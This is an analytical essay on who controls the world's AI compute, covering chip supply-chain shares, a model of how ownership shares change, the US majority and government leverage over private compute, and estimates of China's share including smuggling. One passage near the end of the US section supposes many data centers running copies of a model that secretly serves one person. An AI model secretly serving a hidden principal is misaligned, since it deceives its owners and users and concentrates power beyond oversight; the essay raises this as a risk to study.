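Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) describes the supply chain. A designer such as Nvidia or Google sends its design to TSMC, which makes the logic, the part that does the calculating. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that supplies it with data. TSMC then joins the two in a step called advanced packaging. The most precise machines in TSMC's factories come from one Dutch company, ASML.

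The table uses Epoch AI's estimates for the third quarter of 2025, the last quarter that its published breakdown by designer covers in full. The shares are calculated from the capacities.

| Designer | Capacity sold (H100e) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2.37 million | 61% |
| Google | 0.80 million | 20% |
| Amazon | 0.39 million | 10% |
| AMD | 0.20 million | 5% |
| Huawei | 0.13 million | 3% |

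TSMC makes chips for the first four, which gives it about 97% of the total. Huawei lost access to TSMC because of US export controls and relies on a separate manufacturing chain.

Nvidia's share depends on the unit. Epoch AI also publishes a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. By that measure, Nvidia designed about 70% of the compute sold in the same quarter and 73% in the next. There is little sign that Google has displaced Nvidia since. The TPUs shipped in the third quarter of 2026 totaled 2 million H100e, a little over a fifth of estimated world sales and about the same share as a year earlier.

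Nvidia keeps very few of the chips it designs. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, Nvidia's cloud service runs mostly on chips that it has sold to other companies and rents back, and it rents at least some of the compute for its own research. TSMC makes chips to order, so its own holdings are presumably tiny.

### What a maker controls

When chips are scarce, TSMC and the memory companies choose which chip designers to supply, and Nvidia chooses which data center builders to supply. In late 2024 and early 2025 the main bottleneck was packaging, and Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon took nearly all of TSMC's output. Memory then became the tighter limit. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that Nvidia's share of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) rose from roughly 45% in early 2024 to over 75% by the end of 2025, and projects that the shortage will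 last through 2027.

TSMC also has customers outside AI. The four designers used only about 11% of the world's most advanced logic capacity in 2024 and 2025, and much of the rest went into phones and computers. AI companies could therefore get more logic capacity by outbidding other buyers, which they couldn't do with memory. This will get harder as Nvidia's next chips, Rubin, move to a newer manufacturing process. Culpium's *Apple is Fighting for TSMC Capacity as Nvidia Takes Center Stage* explains that TSMC generally builds a new factory for each new process instead of converting an old one, so buyers who want the newest process have to share the capacity already built for it.

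Scarcity also lets makers charge more. Nvidia's gross margin is about 75%, so a chip that costs $25 to make sells for about $100. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia received about 80% of the money spent on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025, noticeably more than its share of the compute. Google gets about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar from its TPU v6e as buyers get from Nvidia's GB300, partly because Google pays its suppliers' prices rather than Nvidia's.

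Nvidia can't charge whatever it likes, because four or five customers provide about half of its data center revenue and some of them design their own chips. SemiAnalysis argues that the cost advantage of Google's TPU is so large that companies benefit from having the option to use TPUs even before they run any, presumably because Nvidia offers them better terms. Broadcom, Google's partner on the TPU, has also begun shipping OpenAI's first chip, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. But nearly every alternative to Nvidia still depends on TSMC, so competition among chip designers weakens TSMC much less than it weakens Nvidia.

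A maker's most lasting power is over future supply. Capacity takes time to build, so decisions about it limit what anyone can buy for years afterwards. Epoch AI cites industry estimates that TSMC's packaging capacity grew from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 two years later. Some buyers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, presumably in return for a claim on the output. Broadcom, a supplier, is helping to finance data centers for OpenAI and Anthropic.

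A chipmaker can't run anything on the chips it has sold. Nvidia had sold roughly 13 million H100e by the end of 2025, but it can't take them back from a customer it distrusts. Owners may still depend on Nvidia for software updates and repairs, though their chips would keep working if sales stopped. A maker could keep more control by building limits into the hardware. In *AI 2027*'s slowdown ending, for example, some chips can run only one AI.

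Only one actor can own more than half of the world's chips, but Nvidia, TSMC and ASML each hold more than half of a different stage of the chip supply chain. That lets each of them block production of much of the world's new compute, but none can make a chip alone or control how anyone uses existing chips.

### How new chips change the balance

New production matters because it eventually becomes most of the stock. Suppose an actor owns a share S₀ of the stock today and keeps a constant share f of all new chips. Let g be the factor by which the world's stock grows each year, and T the number of years from now. Assume for now that chips never wear out.

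If the stock today is K, it will be Kg^T after T years, so the world will have added K(g^T − 1). The actor will own its original S₀K plus its share of the additions, fK(g^T − 1). Dividing by the new total gives its share of the stock:

S(T) = f + (S₀ − f)g^(−T)

The last factor, g^(−T), is the fraction of the future stock that already exists. At g = 2.5, today's chips will make up 40% of the stock in one year and 16% in two. An actor's share of the stock therefore moves toward its share of new chips, and the gap between those shares is cut in half every time the stock doubles.

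With the stock growing 2.5-fold a year (g = 2.5), an actor that starts with no chips and gets 60% of all new ones will have 36% of the stock after one year and 50.4% after two. If the stock grew by only 20% a year (g = 1.2), the same actor would need almost ten years to reach a majority.

An owner that has 60% of the stock but gets only 30% of new chips loses its majority in about five months at g = 2.5, and in just over two years at g = 1.2. This happens even if it keeps all its chips, and it ends up with more than it started with.

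Nvidia's own products have gone through this. At the end of September 2024, its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, made up 91% of the computing power Nvidia had sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's quarterly estimates. The next generation, Blackwell, then began to ship. A year later the total had tripled and Hopper's share had fallen to 43%, although Nvidia had kept selling Hoppers throughout. Hoppers made up 21% of the computing power added that year, and putting these numbers into the formula gives the same 43%. Epoch AI found that earlier generations typically fell below half of Nvidia's cumulative compute about four years after their introduction, whereas Hopper took about three.

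When the stock of compute is growing fast, an actor's share of new chips predicts its share of the stock in a year or two better than its current share does. But f has to be the share of new chips that the actor keeps. Nvidia designs about 61% of new compute and keeps almost none of it, so the formula puts its future share of the stock near zero. Predictions of who will control compute therefore need to track who takes delivery of the chips.

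A single quarter of deliveries can also be misleading, as hourly figures were for Qubic's share of Monero. TPU shipments doubled in the third quarter of 2026 partly because Broadcom moved to a more powerful chip. It would be safer to estimate f from a full year of deliveries.

### How fast world capacity is growing

Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that new capacity was growing 2.5-fold a year, which means it doubles every nine months. In 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT, new capacity grew about sixfold. Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 3.3-fold a year covered the whole period since 2022, including that rush.

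Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence isn't statistically significant. Epoch AI suggests that the apparent slowdown could reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had recorded no sales of its Rubin chips by the end of July 2026.

The formula's g is the annual growth factor of the stock, but the 2.5 figure is for new capacity. If new capacity keeps growing at a steady rate, the stock will eventually grow at the same rate, but it isn't quite there yet. The stock roughly tripled to 20 million H100e in 2025, so about 13 million were new. If additions grow 2.5-fold a year from there, the stock will multiply by about 2.7 in 2026 and 2.6 in 2027. Using 2.5 for g therefore slightly understates how quickly shares can change now.

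This pace may not last, because spending on AI chips and data centers is already approaching $1 trillion a year. Epoch AI points out that the stock could keep growing for years even if spending stayed flat, but much more slowly. If production leveled off after a year in which the stock grew 2.5-fold, that year's chips would be 60% of the stock. Making the same amount each year would then increase the stock by 60% in the first year, 38% in the second and 27% in the third.

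The formula still works if total growth since the start replaces g^T. With flat production, the actor that starts from nothing and takes 60% of new chips would need more than eight years to reach a majority. The holder that falls from 60% would keep its majority for ten months instead of five. A slowdown therefore protects whoever is ahead when it begins, and a majority gained just before one could last a long time.

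### What happens when chips wear out

Retiring old chips should make shares change faster. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* leaves out retirement on the grounds that most of the stock is too new for it to matter much. The formula can be extended to check this.

Suppose that every chip works for L years and then stops, and let g be the growth of the stock after retirements. The fraction of the stock made in the last T years, for any T up to L, is then

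w = (1 − g^(−T)) / (1 − g^(−L))

The actor's share is fw + S₀(1 − w), if its old chips are as old on average as everyone else's. When L is very large, this becomes the original formula.

| Yearly growth of stock | Chip life | From 0% to a majority, taking 60% of new chips | From 60% to below half, taking 30% of new chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | Unlimited | 2.0 years | 5.3 months |
| 2.5-fold | 5 years | 1.9 years | 5.2 months |
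| 2.5-fold | 3 years | 1.7 years | 4.9 months |
| 1.2-fold | Unlimited | 9.8 years | 27 months |
| 1.2-fold | 5 years | 3.8 years | 15 months |
| 1.2-fold | 3 years | 2.4 years | 10 months |

Epoch AI's simplification of ignoring chip retirement is reasonable at the present rate of growth. If chips last five years, only about 1% of the stock would retire each year, because five-year-old chips are a small part of the total. If the stock grew only 1.2-fold a year, about 12% would retire each year, and buyers would have to replace those chips before the stock could grow. Most of the change in shares would then come from replacement. Ignoring retirement would therefore make a majority in a slow-growing market look far more durable than it would be.

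How long chips last is uncertain. Epoch AI puts the typical life at three to six years, but a chip can stop being useful for the most advanced work earlier. It also found a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it. Owners short of electricity might also scrap working chips to free up power for better ones, since Nvidia's B200 does about three times as much computation per watt as its A100. That would hurt an actor whose share of new chips had dropped, because its chips would be older than average.

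### Turning production into a majority

A chipmaker could try to become an owner by keeping its chips. If Nvidia kept all of its 61% share of new computing power and everything else stayed the same, it would own half of the world's stock in a little under two years. But it would lose the sales that pay for its orders at TSMC, and it would need enough data centers and power to run the chips. Its customers would turn to Google, AMD and Amazon, and could offer TSMC and the memory companies more for the capacity Nvidia uses. On the same assumptions, TSMC would reach half in under ten months, but it has no right to keep chips made to other companies' designs.

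It would be easier for Nvidia to favor one buyer. If a company already owned 20% of the stock and Nvidia sold it every new chip, it would have a majority in about 17 months, even if it bought nothing from anyone else. Nvidia has good commercial reasons not to depend on a single customer, which would gain enormous power over Nvidia's future. A government might still want this. Directing new chips to one company would take longer than the merger in *AI 2027*, but it would not require rival companies to give up their data centers, as the merger does.

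Refusing to sell is also more powerful when growth is fast. A company that got no new chips from anyone would see its share halve every nine months. If it started with 60%, it would lose its majority in less than three months. TSMC could come close to cutting off a company's supply by itself, but a company refused only by Nvidia could still try to buy from the other 39% or so of the market. In either case, the company would keep its old chips, so a refusal wouldn't stop it from doing anything it could already do.

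A war or an earthquake that stopped TSMC's factories would instead nearly freeze everyone's share. If Huawei kept producing and accounted for 3% of the past year's new capacity, another year at the same rate would add only about 2% to the world's stock. A majority holder could then expect to keep its position until its chips wore out or factories elsewhere replaced TSMC's. A 51% share could therefore last a few months or several years, depending on whether the factories kept running.

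## The United States: a country that already has more than half

Published estimates put the United States at 70% to 75% of the world's AI compute, and its share seems to be rising. It is the only existing actor that may have crossed the 50% threshold, so it is the best test of whether crossing that threshold is dangerous.

### Three measurements of the American share

The most familiar figure for the US share of AI supercomputer performance, about 75%, comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025). The paper lists some 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025, found through company announcements, existing rankings and web searches. Each system had to be on one campus, use chips suited to training AI, and have at least 1% of the performance of the fastest such system when it started work. China had 15% of the total performance. Britain, Germany and Japan, all leaders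 in older kinds of supercomputing, had very little.

The list covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and its coverage is uneven. Google publishes little about its TPUs, and Federal Reserve staff (2026), who reused the data, treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds. Pilz and colleagues still think the shares are broadly representative. The shares would have to be far off for the United States not to have a majority. If the list covers 15% of world capacity, the United States falls below half only if it has less than 46% of the capacity the list misses.

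Epoch AI has since used customs records to trace where AI chips go, adding estimates of the chips countries make for themselves. Its *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72% of the AI compute acquired since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China. A Taiwanese news report, 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, explains that the tracing works because nearly all advanced AI chips go through packaging plants in Taiwan. It also puts the American share of compute acquired in the first half of 2026 at 78%.

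If those six months supplied about 40% of the compute acquired since 2022, as Epoch AI's growth estimates imply, the US share of compute acquired before 2026 was about 68%. If the US keeps taking 78% of new chips while the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, it would have about 76% of the stock a year later. Customs records cover far more chips than a list of known machines, though they can miss chips that smugglers later move elsewhere.

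Epoch AI attributes 71% of world AI compute to the five hyperscalers, all of them American. This figure is based on sales and counts their chips wherever they are located. It is a minimum for the United States because it excludes every other American owner. Adding CoreWeave's 4% brings the total to 75%.

These methods have different weaknesses, so their rough agreement is good evidence that the United States has well over half of the world's AI compute. But the similar percentages make it easy to miss that the methods measure different things.

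### Location, ownership and law

Suppose that 72% of the world's compute is in the United States and that American companies own 75%. The share that is both in the United States and American-owned could be as low as 72 + 75 − 100 = 47%. The real overlap is probably much larger, since the big American companies have built mostly at home. Still, the published shares alone don't prove that it exceeds half of the world's compute.

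A third set contains the chips that American law can reach. It is larger than the other two because export rules can still apply to an American chip after a foreign company buys it, and American courts can give American companies orders about what they hold abroad. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, for example, a US company may have to hand over data it stores in another country.

| Example | On US soil | American owner | Reach of US law |
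|---|---|---|---|
| Google data center in Iowa | Yes | Yes | Full |
| Planned New Jersey site of Nebius, a Dutch company | Yes | No | Full over the site |
| Amazon data centers in the Persian Gulf | No | Yes | Orders to the company, and export rules |
| Planned Indian site of Reliance, an Indian company | No | No | Export rules on the Nvidia chips |
| Huawei chips in China | No | No | Very little in practice |

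Some projects are hard to assign to one country. Epoch AI lists a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi that G42, an Emirati company, will build and then run with several American companies. OpenAI is to use one gigawatt of it. By a very rough estimate, the whole campus would have 20 million H100e in 2030, as much as chipmakers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. If the world's stock kept growing 2.5-fold a year, though, the campus would be only about 1% of it at the end of 2030.

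The users of these chips are yet another group. In April 2026, when Epoch AI published its study of chip smuggling, US rules generally allowed Chinese customers to rent compute outside China, subject to sanctions checks and restrictions on what they did with it. A chip could therefore be in Malaysia, belong to an American company, fall under American export law and be rented by a Chinese company. The November 2026 export rule now requires a license for large rentals of this kind.

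*AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 137 positions that a country can hold, and finds similar mismatches across the industry. Companies based in Switzerland hold nine positions, but only one involves work done in Switzerland. Vietnam has one position through its own companies and four on its territory. Liu and Turobov add that neither a company's home country nor the location of its work establishes government control by itself. A government can arrest people and cut power lines on its own soil, but abroad it has to work through a company that may have reasons to resist, or through a host government with its own plans.

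### The objection

The United States passed half of the world's AI compute some time ago and now has 72%. This hasn't given it visible dominance, so a share just over half looks like a poor warning sign. All other countries combined have only about 40% as much compute as the United States, so no coalition could match it. Yet it still produces only about a quarter of world output and can't dictate to Russia or North Korea, and its lead in chips didn't prevent Iran's strikes on Amazon data centers.

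Part of this objection comes from confusing danger with harm. A threshold is meant to give warning before anyone misuses power, so years without a disaster don't refute it. But they do make it less convincing, and its defenders should explain why there hasn't been one.

They could say that the United States isn't a single actor, or that AI is still too weak for a share of it to confer much power. Or they could say that the danger is already real. That last answer is hard to combine with the other two, because the United States can pose this danger today only if it is unified enough and AI is powerful enough.

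### Can Washington direct private compute?

The government owns little of this compute. Pilz and colleagues found that companies' share of AI supercomputer performance rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, while the public share fell below 20%. If the same split holds in the United States, all US public bodies, including public laboratories, have less than 15% of the world total. To use the rest of the country's compute, the government has to persuade, pay or compel its owners.

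A 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic tested how well the US government can impose its terms on an AI company. The Pentagon used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, under contracts that prohibited its use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On February 24, he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept that term, and the company refused. President Trump then told federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic, MeriTalk reported.

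On March 3 Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. No American company had received that label before, according to the law firm Mayer Brown in *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). The Pentagon gave its staff up to 180 days to remove Claude.

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal court in California set aside the designation under one law. On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld it under the other by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the appeals court's reasoning. That second law, passed in 2018, covers the risk that someone may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority held that good intentions are no defense, since the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic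 does it." Anthropic pointed out that it has no remote switch to turn Claude off. The majority answered that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever.

Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the law was about sabotage and deception, and that Anthropic had been open about its restrictions. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. On October 13, Anthropic petitioned the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in November (Krumins and Ligon, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to take it because that court has reversed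 rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

The government won the right to stop using Claude and to keep it out of its contractors' military work, but it did not get Claude on its own terms or any of Anthropic's compute. Amodei said that the "vast majority" of customers would be unaffected. An April court order reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) mentions evidence that the refusal helped Anthropic's business. Amodei had told employees that Claude had reached second place in the App Store. In May SpaceX, itself a large Pentagon contractor, agreed to rent Anthropic an entire data center, so Anthropic stood to gain compute despite the dispute.

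A broader designation could have done much more damage. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle all have cloud contracts with the Pentagon. A rule that barred contractors from any business with Anthropic, instead of only from using Claude on military work, would have made them choose between the Pentagon and a major customer. Anthropic could then have lost much of its compute without the government seizing any chips. It isn't clear that the courts would allow this, but the D.C. Circuit's reading of the law makes it more plausible.

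The US government acts most like a single owner in its export policy. It can refuse to let chips leave the country, and American companies generally have to obey. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) argues that the chip shortage has increased this leverage and strengthened the case for putting every chip to its best use. At home, though, chips mostly go to whoever pays, and CNAS worries that scientists will be unable to afford them. Even the policy toward China is unsettled. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) describes a choice between bargaining over the controls and enforcing them strictly, and predicts something in between.

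The federal government also shares control over where American compute goes. Cities and counties regulate land use, and state regulators set many of the terms on which utilities supply power. In August 2025, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, refused to annex land for a large data center project linked to Amazon. A Texas law from the same year requires big new electricity users to let the grid operator cut them off in an emergency. Such restrictions can delay or move a data center that the federal government wants, but they don't let a state decide what any chip computes.

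The reply that the United States isn't one actor therefore mostly holds for the use of chips inside the country, though mostly not for their export. That is enough to answer the objection that the country already has more than half of the world's AI compute, because the fear behind the majority threshold is of an actor who can direct all of that compute to a single purpose. The country's 72% share is also a bad guide to how worried anyone should be, since it could stay the same for years while the government gained more control over the compute.

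### Is AI still too weak for the share to matter?

A rough calculation suggests that AI compute in the United States at the end of 2025 was equivalent to about 13 million white-collar workers, less than a tenth of the American labor force of roughly 170 million. OpenAI's 1.74 million H100 equivalents drew 1.9 gigawatts. At the same rate, the 16 million then running worldwide would have drawn about 17.5 gigawatts, with 12.6 of them in the United States if its share was 72%. The calculation then uses Dwarkesh Patel's figure of a million white-collar workers per gigawatt. Even this estimate assumes that all the chips do office work and that AI systems can do it as well as people.

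The answer gets weaker every year as AI compute grows. Pilz and colleagues found that computation per watt in leading AI supercomputers rose 1.34-fold a year. If world compute grows 2.5-fold a year and efficiency keeps improving at that pace, power use grows about 1.9-fold a year. American AI compute would then match the American labor force in early 2030. This would happen sooner if better chips and software let each gigawatt do the work of more people, and later if construction slowed.

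This reply also changes what the threshold means. If a majority of compute is harmless while AI is weak and dangerous once AI is strong, then the danger depends on both compute share and AI capability, and both have to be measured. A company with 30% of the compute in 2030 could command far more AI labor than the entire United States did in 2025.

### Is the danger already real?

Some people who think America's lead already makes it dominant welcome this. Capri (2026), in *The AI race isn't about models, it's about infrastructure*, expects the United States to remain dominant as long as it controls the infrastructure. Some commercial evidence supports this view. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn only about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. But a country can lead an industry without dominating other countries, as Japan did in consumer electronics.

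The court record in Anthropic's case contains a more worrying example. On January 3, 2026, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to press reports that Anthropic submitted, the company raised concerns with Palantir, a defense contractor, about the role of Anthropic's technology in the operation. Bot Mutiny doesn't establish how large that role was. The United States captured Panama's ruler, Manuel Noriega, in 1990 without AI, so Maduro's capture is better evidence of American military power than of what a compute majority adds to it.

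A more defensible version of this reply is that other countries depend on the United States for chips. The US government can already decide which countries get advanced chips, and the countries it refuses have few alternatives. People abroad may reasonably call this power over them dangerous. It comes less from the stock of chips in American data centers than from control over new supply, which the United States would keep for some time even if its share of the stock fell to 40%.

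### How the majority could pass to one actor

The United States has 72% of the world's compute, so someone drawing only on compute there would need about 69% of the country's total to control half of the world's. No two companies together have that much, since Google, the largest owner, has about a quarter and every other company has less. A president would therefore have to command at least three companies, and a company would have to absorb at least two others.

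A merger on that scale would break antitrust law unless the government waived it. The Defense Production Act might let a president direct the companies' capacity, although nobody has used it that way. Congress could also pass a new law, most likely during a war or after a frightening AI incident. Control of most of the world's AI compute might then change hands with most Americans' approval.

The government could also gain control of this compute through ordinary contracts. The Pentagon wanted its suppliers to allow "any lawful use", and if every large AI company agreed, officials would face fewer refusals from companies. They would still have to pay for the compute, and the companies could still serve other customers. A term giving the government priority access to capacity in an emergency would go much further, because officials could turn many separate holdings into something like a single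 holding by declaring an emergency.

Courts are the obvious check on this, and the Anthropic case gives mixed evidence about how quickly they act. The California judge temporarily blocked the ban on Claude within about three weeks of the lawsuit. The Pentagon's other designation stayed in force during the six months the D.C. Circuit took to rule, and it is still in force. Six months would be long enough to train a new model, and a later ruling could not easily undo that.

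AI may also let one person control most American compute without owning it. If most American data centers ran copies of one model that secretly served that person, they would still have many different owners. The D.C. Circuit majority made a related point when it treated training as a form of continuing control. Someone else may own the chips that run Claude for the Pentagon, but what Claude will do on them depends largely on Anthropic.

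### Countries with little compute

Other governments can't do much about the American share soon, and their building plans suggest different responses to it. The Emirates are hosting American companies. Saudi Arabia is building through its own company, Humain, with chips from Nvidia and AMD, while a planned one-gigawatt campus in France is meant to serve the French developer Mistral. These projects give their hosts some say over compute, but most rely on American chips and so on American permission. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that such sites may also attract adversaries who want to harm a rival.

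Governments may also be overlooking leverage they already have. Liu and Turobov reviewed 117 policy documents from most of 47 countries and territories, the European Union and the OECD. They found that the documents tend to mention visible things such as language models and investment, and leave out the materials, packaging and networking equipment these depend on. A country with hardly any AI compute might still make something that American data centers can't do without, as the Netherlands does with ASML's machines. The documents don't show what officials think in private, and a government with leverage may prefer not to advertise it.

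For countries that depend on American AI, it matters less whether the United States is one actor. A hospital in Brazil that depends on an American model could lose it if the US government restricted access or the company withdrew. Because American companies compete, the hospital could switch to another supplier if the company withdrew, but a government restriction would apply to all of them.

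## China's uncounted chips: how wrong share estimates can be

The United States has such a large majority of the world's AI compute that rough data are enough to establish it. China's share is much harder to estimate. Estimates published within a year and a half of one another put it at 15%, just over 5% and about 10%. They differ partly because they use different definitions and partly because some chips reached China illegally. Errors this large could also keep observers from noticing when an actor passes 50%.

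### Three figures for one country

| Estimate | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 15% (May 2025) | Known AI clusters in China | Most of the world's capacity, which isn't on the list |
| Just over 5% (end of 2025) | Chips that Chinese companies bought through official channels, including Huawei's | Smuggled chips and compute rented abroad |
| About 10% (October 2026) | Compute that has ended up in China since 2022, including chips China makes itself | Compute rented abroad, and possibly some smuggled chips |

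The 15% comes from the list of clusters that Pilz and colleagues analyzed, which Epoch AI has since retired. Federal Reserve staff treat the list's figures for China as minimums, but China's share could still be below 15%, because the list also misses many American machines.

The 5% is about a million H100e out of 20 million. Epoch AI found that China's share by this measure had been falling, so the later date explains part of the difference from 15%. Smuggling explains part of the difference from 10%. Nvidia's sales include smuggled chips, so the world total already counts them, but under other owners. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e. Assigning those to China would raise its share to about 9%, with a range of 7% to 13% across the study's 90% interval.

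China's share also depends on the unit. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, according to 何, but only 10% of the computing power, so its average chip has about half the capacity of the average chip elsewhere. Before April 2025, China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, which Nvidia designed to comply with export rules. That was probably about 1.5 million chips, but they count as only 220,000 H100 equivalents. H20s are better at inference than that rating suggests, so China's share of inference capacity could be higher than its share of H100 equivalents.

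### How many chips did smugglers move?

The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, tightened the rules a year later, and extended them to the H20 in April 2025. Epoch AI estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers had moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 is about 3% of the world's AI compute and a third of China's. At the top of the range, smuggled chips would make up most of China's AI compute.

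The study uses two kinds of evidence of chip smuggling. Diversion evidence, from indictments and press investigations, covers how chips left the legal supply chain. Resale evidence covers dealers inside China, where selling these chips is legal. Every smuggled chip has to be both diverted and resold, so each kind of evidence gives a separate estimate of the total smuggled.

Known allegations of diversion add up to about 282,000 H100e, and two cases make up nearly 90% of that. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, or about 141,000 H100e, through a front company. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 amount to about 111,000 H100e.

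Neither case is proven. The Supermicro indictment specifies only $510 million worth of servers that reached China, and nobody has publicly established where Megaspeed's missing chips went. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, reports that Megaspeed has a complicated ownership structure with possible ties to China.

Epoch AI lowers the total for allegations that may be false or exaggerated, then raises it for undetected smuggling. A simplified version of the calculation takes the midpoint of the study's range for each of the two big cases, which reduces the total to about 190,000 H100e. Multiplying by 80%, the study's median for the accuracy of the reports, leaves about 153,000. If investigators detect a quarter of all diversion, the true total is four times as large, or about 610,000. The full model, a Monte Carlo simulation that repeatedly draws a random value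 for each uncertain input, gives a median of 530,000.

The detection rate is mostly a guess. Epoch AI based it partly on the rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which are about 25% and 33%. It argues that shipments are easier to detect than to intercept, because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier ones. The study's 90% interval for the rate runs from 10% to 80% in the main text, but a footnote puts the upper end at 60%. In the simplified version of the model, a rate of 10% gives 1.5 million diverted H100e and a rate of 80% gives 190,000. The full model's interval is almost the same, 180,000 to 1.6 million, so most of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate.

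For the resale estimate, Epoch AI multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. The Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 distributors in 2024, and The New York Times found nearly 100 shops. Epoch AI uses a range of 38 to 150 dealers for that year, each typically selling about 200 to 12,000 chips. It also allows for chips that buyers import without a dealer, which it thinks are a minority. Its median estimate is 700,000 H100e, with an even wider interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

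The final figure is a weighted average of random draws from both models, with more weight on the diversion model. Averaging narrows the interval, which is justified only if the models' errors are largely independent. They may not be, because five cases appear in both sets of evidence. Epoch AI also calls it almost certain that the true total exceeds 300,000, although its diversion model allows for a much lower total.

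Earlier estimates are lower, but their ranges overlap with this one. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimates about 140,000 chips for 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended this estimate to 2025.

| Total for 2024 and 2025 | CNAS and ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 378,000 | 466,000 |
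| H100e | 452,000 | 663,000 |

The estimates differ more in H100e than in chips because Epoch AI assumes that smugglers moved newer models, with Nvidia's Blackwell generation making up about half of the 2025 total. The agreement between the estimates is weaker evidence than it looks because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI's resale model also follows CNAS.

### Malaysia's missing exports

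Trade statistics provide a check that doesn't depend on indictments. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smugglers have more reason to mislabel goods when they leave Malaysia, which has required permits for shipping American AI chips since 2025, than when they arrive in China.

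The Supermicro case implies a price of roughly $18,000 per H100e. At that price, the $3.2 billion gap would buy about 180,000 H100e, or just under 1% of the world's stock. Adding this to the 660,000 would double-count chips, because that figure is meant to cover every route into China. Trade records can also disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third country, and not every server contains AI chips.

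Malaysia's imports are harder to interpret. Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia reached $1.9 billion in March 2025, up 366% in a year, but Tom's Hardware noted that Malaysia might simply be entering the data center business. Buyers also had a reason to stock up before the AI Diffusion Rule took effect.

Malaysian authorities catch some shipments. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes servers that the shipper declared as electrical components. At the same price, the servers would amount to about 700 H100e, roughly a thousandth of Epoch AI's median.

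### Other ways to miscount

Secrecy mainly affects lists of clusters. Pilz and colleagues suspect that Chinese owners have become more secretive, though they don't think this has reduced their list's coverage. Secrecy has less effect on estimates based on chip sales, because even a hidden data center needs chips that somebody made and sold. These estimates are less reliable when the chipmaker is also hard to observe. Epoch AI's sales data include only one Chinese designer, Huawei, and leave out smaller ones such as Cambricon. This probably matters little for now, because Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Even if Huawei produced twice the expected amount, China's share of new chips would rise by less than three percentage points.

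Analysts also have to guess who bought the chips. Epoch AI relies heavily on the part of commercial research that research firms make public, and it can't identify the owners of a significant minority of chips. About a sixth of the world's compute is outside the hyperscalers, CoreWeave, SpaceXAI and China, spread among dozens of small cloud companies, state-backed projects and others. An actor with 40% of the world's compute that secretly controlled most of these owners would have a majority.

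None of the three estimates for China includes compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. Fortune (2025) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers carried hard drives of data to Malaysia, planning to build AI models in data centers there and bring the models home. For every million H100e that Chinese companies were renting abroad at the end of 2025, the share of world AI compute they used would have been five percentage points higher than the share they owned.

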